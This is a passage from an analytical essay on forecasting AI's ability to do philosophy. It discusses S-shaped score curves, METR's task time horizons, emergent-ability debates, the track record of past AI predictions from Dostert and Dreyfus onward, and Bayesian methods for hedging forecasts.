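A projection needs a scale on which a gain of a given size means the same thing everywhere, and the participants' scale may not be one. Progress seems to have slowed if measured in points, since the score rose by 0.90 and then by 0.60, but it sped up slightly if measured by how much of the remaining gap to a perfect 5 each rise closed, which went from 42% to 48%. If each year closed another 48% of the remaining gap, the score would be 4.66 in 2026 and would never pass 5.

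A projection also holds only if whatever drove past improvement keeps growing. For language models, the drivers are mainly computing power, training data and research effort, and none of these can grow quickly forever. A company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and triples the amount every year would be spending $2.4 trillion five years later. The supply of human writing is also limited, and only a tiny part of it is good philosophy. Researchers might make up for slower growth in computing by finding ways to get more out of it, but the projection would then depend on them continuing to do so.

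Finally, a trend can be projected only if the same inputs keep producing the same kind of improvement. A major change in training methods can end that within months, as happened when reasoning models arrived.

### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

Scores on a test with a maximum often follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while the test is too hard for nearly every system, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A common formula for such a curve is

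score = *L* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *m* is the time *t* at which the score reaches half of *L*. While the score is far below the ceiling, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, in which the score multiplies by the same factor each year. The table shows two invented curves of this kind, with ceilings of 100% and 40%.

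| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 40 | 27 |
| 8 | 73 | 36 |
| 10 | 92 | 39 |

Up to year 3, the curves stay within about 0.1 points of each other. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone would typically move a score of 7.6% by about a point, so nobody could yet tell which curve a system was on. For this reason, METR, a research non-profit, avoids fitting S-shaped curves to its own data on AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Data from after the bend would settle the question, but by then there would be much less left to forecast.

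A ceiling in scores may also come from the test. If scores on the rated philosophical arguments levelled off, for example, the reason might just be the limits of the expert's marking.

### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a system has the same independent probability of getting each step right. Its probability of getting the whole argument right is that probability raised to the 20th power.

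| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right | Length of argument it gets right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | about 69 steps |

The same improvement can look gradual or sudden depending on the measure. If a system's accuracy on each step of a long argument rises from 90% to 99%, a referee who rejects every paper with a broken argument will see it go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

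This also makes the second kind of success hard to predict. A forecaster who expects a step accuracy of 0.97 next year should expect 54% of whole arguments to succeed. If the accuracy turns out to be 0.99, 82% will succeed, so an error of two points in step accuracy produces an error of 28 points in the forecast for whole arguments.

Real arguments are more complicated than a chain of independent steps. Some conclusions have two independent supports, so one bad step does no harm, and a system that misunderstands a concept may get every step that uses it wrong. A system may also catch its own mistakes. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, finding and fixing half of its errors would raise its chance of completing a 20-step argument correctly from 36% to 60%. A modest improvement in judging arguments could therefore look like a large improvement in writing them.

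### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers argued about such leaps in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On certain tasks, including some arithmetic, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. This seemed to make projection hopeless, since the next model might have abilities that earlier models gave no sign of.

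Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right receives no credit if the test demands the exact answer. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With enough test questions, they also found that small models already did slightly better than chance. They made similar jumps appear in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

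Both groups were right about something important. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so a sudden rise in exact answers is a real change in a model's usefulness, even if Schaeffer and colleagues' measure rises smoothly. But the smooth measure does mean that forecasters may be able to predict the change if they track the right quantity. This is fairly easy in hindsight, but doing it in advance requires knowing how small improvements combine into a success, which in the example above means knowing that the argument has 20 steps.

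Later attempts to predict task performance had mixed results. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI correctly predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Yet GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. Research on observational scaling laws found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that researchers could predict from weaker models. All of this work used tasks with answer keys, so it gives little help in predicting when a model will write a good objection to utilitarianism.

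### METR's measure of task length

METR tries to avoid the problem of a maximum score by measuring how long a task an AI system can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors proposed the measure, which works roughly like this:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
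2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*.
4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve in step 3 has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

where α reflects the agent's ability and β is how much its chances suffer each time the task doubles in length. The two sides are zero when the agent has an even chance, so its horizon is the length at which log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = α/β.

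A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success can vary widely from one such task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

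In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains the general pattern by supposing that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute that the task would take a human. This is the 20-step example with minutes in place of steps. On this account, halving the failure rate per minute doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially if the failure rate keeps halving at regular intervals.

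GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is based on its evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days.

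A projection depends heavily on which rate it uses. Going from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year requires 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at the latest rate and three years at the long-run rate.

### A wrong level and a wrong rate

METR's time horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler, reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

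Requiring higher reliability reduces the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, but has less effect on how quickly that length grows. In the data Ord used, this time horizon doubled every 212 days at 50% success and every 213 days at 80%, but the 80% horizon was about a quarter as long, or two doublings behind. At that pace, agents would take about 14 months to go from completing a task 50% of the time to completing it 80% of the time.

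Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the horizon for real work stayed 33 times shorter, it would be five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolation predicts. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

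This is good evidence that horizons on neat, self-contained tasks overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because employees may hand over harder work as the agents improve, hiding some of the progress. Tasks can also fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing permission. If 15% of tasks failed that way, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short even if it was good at long tasks.

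### Limits of the scale

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI system can complete doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for the systems and compared this with how long the task took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between length and difficulty will stay roughly regular for tasks longer than those in the data.

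Long tasks are also the hardest to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and relied on estimates for the others. In May it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates too.

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure does not work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time people needed for video-understanding tasks poorly predicted whether AI systems would succeed at them. METR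 also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it, which is a reason for caution in applying the trend to essays.

### Could philosophy have a comparable measure?

METR has started to test judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in the November update rated philosophical arguments less well than humans did. In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These labels show progress, but they only rank the models, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

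The time a philosopher spends on a problem is a poor measure of its difficulty. Edmund Gettier refuted the standard definition of knowledge in three pages in 1963, while other philosophers have spent decades on systems that hardly anyone accepts. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and philosophers have no agreed test of success. Counting publication as success would make the standard depend on the journal and the referees, and counting only solved problems would leave few human times to average.

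Comparing essays in pairs is more promising because the resulting scale has no fixed top. Suppose experts prefer a new model's essays to an older model's three times out of four, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the next model beats the new one by the same odds, a simple statistical model implies that it would beat the oldest by 9 to 1.

A trend based on graders' preferences can only track improvements the graders can recognize. Once two models both write better than the graders can judge, the graders will prefer each about half the time, even if one is far better. The trend would then flatten, just as it would if AI philosophy had stopped improving. Researchers could look for hidden differences by giving the graders more time, letting them discuss the essays and showing them published criticism. If the graders then preferred one model, their earlier limits had at least partly caused the flattening.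 If they still had no preference, the models might be equal or the graders might need more help.

The errors on the rated philosophical arguments show how little we can project from what we have. GPT-3.5 scored 0.158, GPT-4o scored 0.146 about a year and a half later, and GPT-5 scored 0.080 some 15 months after that. We can project 18 months beyond GPT-5, to early 2027, in at least three ways:

| Assumption | Projected error |
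|---|---|
| Falls by as much as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 0.068 |
| Keeps falling by the same percentage per month as from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 0.039 |
| Keeps falling by the same amount per month as from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 0.001 |

The last projected error is hardly believable, since even careful experts disagree with one another by more than that. METR's finding that newer models still fall short of humans also counts against very rapid progress, though METR may have used different arguments and raters. The other two projected errors remain plausible, and one is nearly twice as large as the other.

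### How reasoning models changed the trends

Until 2024, developers improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more text, and many projections assumed this would continue. With reasoning models, developers could also improve performance by using more computing power for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning before each answer. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. There were no very large jumps, so a forecaster watching only the latest score might have missed that progress was speeding up.

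Small changes in the growth rate compound quickly. A forecaster who projected at the start of 2024 that the horizon would double every 210 days would have expected it to grow about 33-fold by November 20, 2026. With Greenblatt's rates for 2024 and 2025, and a doubling time of 3.6 months for 2026, it would have grown about 200-fold. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of about six in less than three years, which is too large an error for it to be useful, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions of METR's tests.

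The faster rate could also be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computing used in training and its share grows tenfold each year. After two years it uses all the computing and can grow only as fast as the total. If the faster rate came from that growing share, progress should then slow.

Another possible cause, AI systems speeding up AI research, would have the opposite effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI systems were doing research. If so, better systems could raise the rate further. METR stresses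 that the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes growth in research effort from progress becoming easier, as happened with reinforcement learning. More AI research effort could speed up mathematics and programming while doing much less for philosophy. AI agents can run thousands of experiments on how to train models to program better, because a program marks the results within minutes, but an experiment on how to train better judges of moral arguments may have to wait for experts to read the results.

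Mathematics and philosophy scores both rose as models got bigger. But the extended thinking used by reasoning models helped mainly with mathematics, so the trend in one field was no longer a fair guide to the trend in the other.

Software trends have therefore been reasonable guides for about a year ahead, while the accuracy of longer projections has depended heavily on whether developers kept training models in the same way. For philosophy, where we have fewer measurements and no agreed scale, projecting even one generation of models ahead is uncertain. If the next change in training is a reliable way to reward good judgement on open questions, AI philosophy could improve much faster than any past score suggests.

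## How well have earlier forecasts from AI's successes and failures done?

People have been predicting AI's future from its early successes and failures since the 1950s, and we can now check many of those predictions. Some expected a small success to lead quickly to a large one, while others took a failure for a permanent limit.

### The first-step fallacy

In January 1954 a computer translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English in front of officials and journalists. Leon Dostert, who ran the project at Georgetown University with IBM, predicted that machine translation might be a reality in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence".

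The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules, whose workings Hutchins (2004) explains. The Russian stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose between them by checking the ending that followed. It never looked beyond the neighbouring items, and no word had more than two possible translations. The sentences included no questions or negatives. The journalists most liked the sentences that weren't about chemistry, and the team had written dictionary entries to fit those. The English was good partly because the program only had to translate these prepared sentences. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the program for a few months and then dropped its approach.

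The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy, the assumption that a successful first step puts the last one within reach. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes Bar-Hillel's explanation that researchers had quickly solved many translation problems, but that these were "just the simplest ones". Dreyfus adds that by the enthusiasts' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon.

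But a first step is sometimes a good sign. The Wright brothers' first flights in 1903 lasted less than a minute, and by 1919 two pilots had flown nonstop across the Atlantic. Planes could fly further with better engines and wings, but nobody can reach the moon by climbing a taller tree. We can't tell which case we are in unless we know what problems remain, and we can't learn that from a successful demonstration. Dostert's demonstration would have gone just as well whether good general translation was five years away or fifty, so its likelihood ratio between those two possibilities was close to one.

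Dreyfus collected other examples. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess program Simon wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, 30 years later than he had predicted. Another leading researcher praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Pappus had published the same proof, which shows that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, around the year 300. Readers could easily mistake an old argument in an AI-written philosophy paper for a new one in the same way, since hardly anyone knows the whole literature.

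The 1954 demonstration later misled people in the opposite direction, by making real progress look like decline. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee set up by the US government funders of the research, complained that machine translations needed a lot of editing when the 1954 output had needed none. Hutchins considers the comparison invalid, because the Georgetown team had designed the 1954 program for a small sample of sentences. The same could happen in philosophy if the first AI-written papers to attract attention are ones that humans heavily corrected or picked from hundreds of drafts.

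### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found much the same pattern in them, with early success followed by unexpected difficulties. He argued that people can notice what matters in a situation, and tolerate ambiguity, without following explicit rules, and that digital computers can't. He concluded that "the boundary is near", and sorted tasks by how far he thought programmers could get with them:

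| Task | Dreyfus's assessment in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in simple formal systems | Programmable | Programs did well |
| Chess | Programmable only to a small extent | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Programmable only to a small extent | A computer beat a top professional in 2016 |
| Translating natural language | Intractable for digital computers | Programs translated most ordinary text usefully by the 2010s |
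| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Intractable for digital computers | Programs became good at it in the 2010s |

Dreyfus's most specific claims did no better. He argued that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which Papert (1968) mocked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people.

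Even so, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call much of Dreyfus's paper "astoundingly prescient". He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he gave good reasons, such as the difficulty computers would have with ambiguous language. They think he went wrong mainly by pushing his predictions to extremes, and he didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods.

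Dreyfus had strong evidence against building AI from explicit rules, but he took it as evidence against digital computers. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that the hard problems might need a different type of computer, one that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That fairly describes a neural network, yet neural networks run on digital computers. Anyone who says today that language models will never do good philosophy should specify whether the obstacle is current training, neural networks or computers in general. Editors' complaints about forgotten formalisms are some evidence about current training but almost none about computers in general.

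Dreyfus's predictions were much closer to what happened in the few decades after 1965 than those of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. This would have been hard to foresee in 1965, when every reasonable sign suggested that the organisers' predictions were more reliable. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Dreyfus was an outsider with no apparent background in AI. The organisers included Shannon and the designer of an IBM computer, and they had a detailed plan. They hoped that ten people could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts.

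Experts have done no better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 such predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found them little better than guesses. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. Over a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

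### Forecasts about machine philosophy

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, someone asked on an online forum whether language models were already close to superhuman philosophy. The poster imagined several models generating, criticising and refining arguments after further training on the philosophical literature. The poster also suggested that PaLM, then Google's leading model, might already be able to write philosophy that human philosophers would find harder to criticise than anything by a human. The only full answer came from a Google employee who worked with language models and firmly disagreed. The employee said that PaLM couldn't sustain a long, tightly reasoned text, and that its fluency made its reasoning look better than it was.

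The employee was clearly right about 2022, and the poster's hope would still have been too optimistic four years later, since METR found in November 2026 that models are worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But the poster was too pessimistic about arguments based on scientific theories, such as accounts of consciousness that draw on neuroscience. The post described these as still well beyond language models, but science has turned out to be one of the models' strengths.

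Max Noichl had a similar experience with his essay on philosophical AI, published by AI Impacts. Writing in 2024, he doubted that really strong reasoning was around the corner. One of his examples was that models couldn't reliably answer which European countries start with Q. A few weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, and when he used it to check the essay for typos, its output included the correct answer, that there are none. Noichl had warned in the essay that people who publicly predict what AI can't do often have to correct themselves within months.

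AI's progress in mathematics has since counted against his doubt about reasoning. His doubt that systems like those of 2024 would independently produce philosophy good enough to interest philosophers has held up better. Goldstein supplied the thesis for even the best-known AI-written article, which came two years and several models later.

Most predictions like these are too vague to score. Jacob Pfau tried to make one that could be scored with *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a play-money market in which people bet on the result of a planned experiment. In late 2025, three judges who had studied philosophy would each read short summaries of four ideas they didn't know, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI. They would rank the ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI would pass if at least two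 judges didn't rank its idea last. Its ideas had to be original, but Pfau could choose the most promising ones and use any amount of prompting or extra training, as long as the prompts contained no ideas from the same subfield.

Traders put the chance of success at 26% at one stage, and at 16% in mid-December 2025, when Pfau was preparing instructions for the judges. Pfau, who had bet on success but promised to stop trading before the experiment, thought odds of about 10% were too low because the test was so noisy. Suppose the AI's idea has a probability *w* of beating any one of the encyclopedia's ideas, and treat the comparisons as independent. Then

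chance of passing with one judge: *p* = 1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>3</sup>

chance of passing with at least two of three: 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>

If *w* is 25%, then *p* is 58% and the AI succeeds 62% of the time overall. By the same formula, a 16% chance of success means the AI's idea would beat a given encyclopedia idea only about 9% of the time.

The formula overestimates the AI's chances, as Pfau suspected, because the comparisons aren't independent. If all four ideas were equally good, the AI's would avoid last place 75% of the time, but the formula gives 87.5%. Still, the AI could easily succeed with ideas that were clearly worse than the encyclopedia's, or fail with ideas that were just as good. However the three judges voted, the result would justify only a small change in anyone's forecast. The prediction was precise enough to score, but one experiment this small couldn't show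 whether the traders had understood AI's philosophical ability or been lucky.

### Puzzles and patches

In December 2024 Rebecca Lowe, who has a PhD in philosophy, wrote that OpenAI's o1 could easily get one too. Rob Hughes, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic*, told readers to ask a chatbot how a man, a boat and a goat can cross a river safely, and then to stop wasting their time. In the usual puzzle the man also has a wolf and a cabbage, and needs several trips. Here he can row across with the goat, but several chatbots Hughes tried gave a long solution anyway. A graduate student promptly put the question to o1, which got it right.

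Joshua Harris replied that this was almost certainly a patch, since wrong answers to the puzzle had gone viral many times. Hughes then confirmed that o1 could solve the puzzle and tried variations on others. He asked how to get exactly four litres of water with a 4-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap. o1 filled the 5-litre jug and poured from it into the 4-litre jug, instead of just filling the 4-litre jug from the tap. He also asked how someone could walk north, west, south and east, a kilometre each, and end up at the start. Starting half a kilometre south of the equator works, but o1 looked for an answer at the poles and made false assumptions about distances there. Hughes expected companies to patch more of the published puzzles while the underlying limitations remained. The graduate student said it wouldn't be surprising if a model could solve the walking puzzle within a year.

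We can test whether an improvement is a patch by giving the new model and its predecessor newly invented puzzles. If the company only trained the new model on puzzles that people had posted online, that model should do no better than its predecessor. Hughes was right to try new variations, but to find out whether o1 had improved, he also needed to try them on an older model.

Later results suggest that much of the improvement was general. The best models of late 2026 got nearly all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try, and companies could hardly have fixed the models' answers to hundreds of new questions one by one. But the same models did clearly worse when they had to be right consistently, so they still get some questions right only some of the time.

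One commenter posted ChatGPT's criticisms of the metaphysician E. J. Lowe, Rebecca Lowe's father. ChatGPT suggested that his theory might be circular, but the dependencies it listed ran in only one direction, from attributes to modes to substances to kinds. Another commenter, Nicolas Delon, predicted that a model could produce a satisfactory draft at doctoral level within "a few months to a year at most". The closest thing to a public test of this prediction was the Goldstein article, which appeared 19 months later and still needed a philosopher's help. Delon was probably a little too optimistic, although a draft is easier to write than a published article and nobody had agreed on what would count as satisfactory.

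### Essays and exams

AI researchers were too pessimistic about a simpler kind of writing. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them when AI would be able to do various tasks, including writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism check. The median estimate was 2026. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and in OpenAI's tests it got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. On that evidence AI reached the milestone about three years early. The result didn't extend to all school essays, since GPT-4 got only 2 out of 5 on each of the two Advanced Placement English exams.

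The same survey shows how much such forecasts depend on the wording of the question. Researchers gave a median of about 45 years until machines could do every task better than people, but about 120 years until they could take over every job. The median date for the first milestone moved from 2060 to 2047 between the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Many researchers had apparently taken success with language as evidence about AI in general, and we can't yet tell whether they were right.

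Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including philosophy, they expected 57%, but the best score was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could resist pictures designed to mislead them.

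Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. People with excellent records on other questions gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

A more recent forecast was at least close. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* mentions work from the same institute suggesting that AI forecasters would overtake humans in late 2026. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots.

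Forecasts about whole professions have often been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists, who do much more than read one scan at a time. Forecasters of AI philosophy could likewise expect independent research too early, while expecting good exam answers too late.

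### Does evidence from several fields help?

No study seems to have compared the accuracy of AI forecasts based on one field with those based on many. The historical cases aren't strong evidence that using more fields helps. Simon had seen programs succeed in both logic and chess, but he was wrong about the next decade. Dreyfus, who had seen programs struggle in four fields, was wrong about the long run. Nearly all the programs they knew relied on explicit rules, so evidence from four fields was less independent than it looked, and a new method could change the prospects in all of them.

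The inventor Ray Kurzweil had more success with a broad approach. In 1999 he projected exponential trends across many kinds of computer technology and predicted what they would make possible by 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split his predictions into 172 statements and had volunteers assess them, allowing two years' leeway. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive because many were quite specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned put the number correct at 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147, so we should be wary of forecasters who mark their own predictions.

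Breadth can make an average score easier to forecast, but it helps much less when the errors are correlated. Suppose a forecaster's error on each of MMLU's 57 subjects has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the error in the average score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If they correlate at 0.7, it is 8.4 points. Averaging cancels most of the error from surprises that affect a single subject, but little of the error from a new training method that improves them all.

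The forecasts Steinhardt commissioned are consistent with this. They were off by 10 points on the broad benchmark and 37 on mathematics alone. But the mathematics scores started much lower and had more room to rise, so we can't infer much from two benchmarks.

For a proper comparison, researchers could use the scores available at the end of 2023 to predict each benchmark's 2025 score, first from its own history and then from all the benchmarks together, and see which predictions were closer. Philosophy has too few dated scores for such a test, so for now the answer would have to come from other fields.

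## How should forecasts that rest on this evidence be hedged?

Many earlier forecasts about AI were too vague to score, and many of the others were far too confident. A forecaster who uses evidence from philosophy can avoid both faults by choosing a target that someone can judge, starting from a base rate, adjusting it for each new piece of evidence, and publishing the result in a form that others can check. The worked examples use invented probabilities to show the method.

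### Choosing a target

Commenters on *Will AI create philosophy before 2030?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, disagreed about what it meant. One saw a huge gap between the chance that an AI comes up with a philosophy as interesting as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and the chance that such a philosophy becomes as popular among academics. Traders who disagree about the odds of a question like this may be interpreting it differently.

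Another Manifold question, on whether a prestigious philosophy journal will accept an original AI-written article by the end of 2028, is much stricter. It lists 26 journals and requires at least 3,000 words, blind review and no human help with the content, not even a suggested topic. Traders put the chance at 45%. But the AI is allowed unlimited attempts, so one lucky paper in a thousand would count. A commenter also pointed out that an academic would have to pose as the author and then confess. Some journals now prohibit AI-written work, so a "no" might reflect journals' rules more than AI's abilities.

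A panel of judges avoids that problem. For example, the target could be:

> By December 31, 2028, an AI system will write ten philosophy essays of at least 5,000 words each, with no human help beyond an instruction stating the length and the deadline, and will choose the best one itself. Five named philosophers will read that essay alongside four recent journal articles, without knowing which is which, and at least three will recommend it for publication.

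This fixes the task, the date, the number of attempts, the human help and the judges. The forecaster should also say what happens if nobody runs the test. The simplest rule is to void the forecast, since otherwise a lack of money would count as a failure of AI.

### From a base rate to a forecast

The base rate is how often similar things have happened. Here it might be the share of comparably hard AI goals, set about two years ahead, that developers reached on time. People will disagree about which goals are comparable, so a forecaster should say which ones they used. Suppose the base rate is 30%.

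Then a model writes an essay from a one-line prompt, and several specialists publish replies to it. Suppose such a result was 80% likely if AI is going to meet the target and 50% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6, and the rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 1.6 gives 0.69, which is a probability of 0.69/1.69, or 41%. Imagining 100 such cases gives the same answer. AI meets the target in 30 of them, and the essay appears in 24 of those 30. The essay also appears in 35 of the other 70. So the essay appears in 59 cases, and AI meets the target in 24 of those, or 41%.

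We can use the same numbers to revise the forecast if no such essay appears by the time we expected one. That happens in 6 of the 30 cases where AI meets the target and in 35 of the other 70, so the forecast should fall to 15%. Someone who raises their forecast after every success but never lowers it when an expected success fails to arrive will end up too optimistic, even if each change seemed sensible.

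Forecasters should write down both likelihoods before they see the result, for instance before the AI Philosophy Competition announces its winners at the end of January 2027. Afterwards, they may be tempted to decide that their own theory predicted the result.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that a month later another philosopher gets a similar essay out of the same model. This should raise the forecast only slightly, because after the first essay we should expect a second one whether or not AI is going to meet the target. If the second essay was then 88% likely given that AI will meet the target and 80% likely given that it won't, its likelihood ratio is only 1.1, and the forecast rises from 41% to 43%. Multiplying by 1.6 again would wrongly raise it to 52%.

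The error grows with each additional essay. After five such essays, a forecaster who treats them as independent will be at 82%, while one who gives each essay after the first a likelihood ratio of 1.1 will be at 50%.

People often make this mistake. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes experiments in which many participants ignored the overlap between related pieces of information, so their beliefs swung too far. News coverage is a prime example of overlapping information. Goldstein's article prompted a long post, hundreds of comments and several news stories, but it still gives a forecaster only one article's worth of evidence.

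The second result should count for more if it would surprise someone who knew about the first and still expected AI to miss the target. An essay from another company's model, in another area of philosophy and with less human help, would be fairly surprising and might deserve a ratio close to 1.6. Strong results on other tests are also partly repeated evidence if they reflect one general ability, as in the one-factor example.

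### Failures

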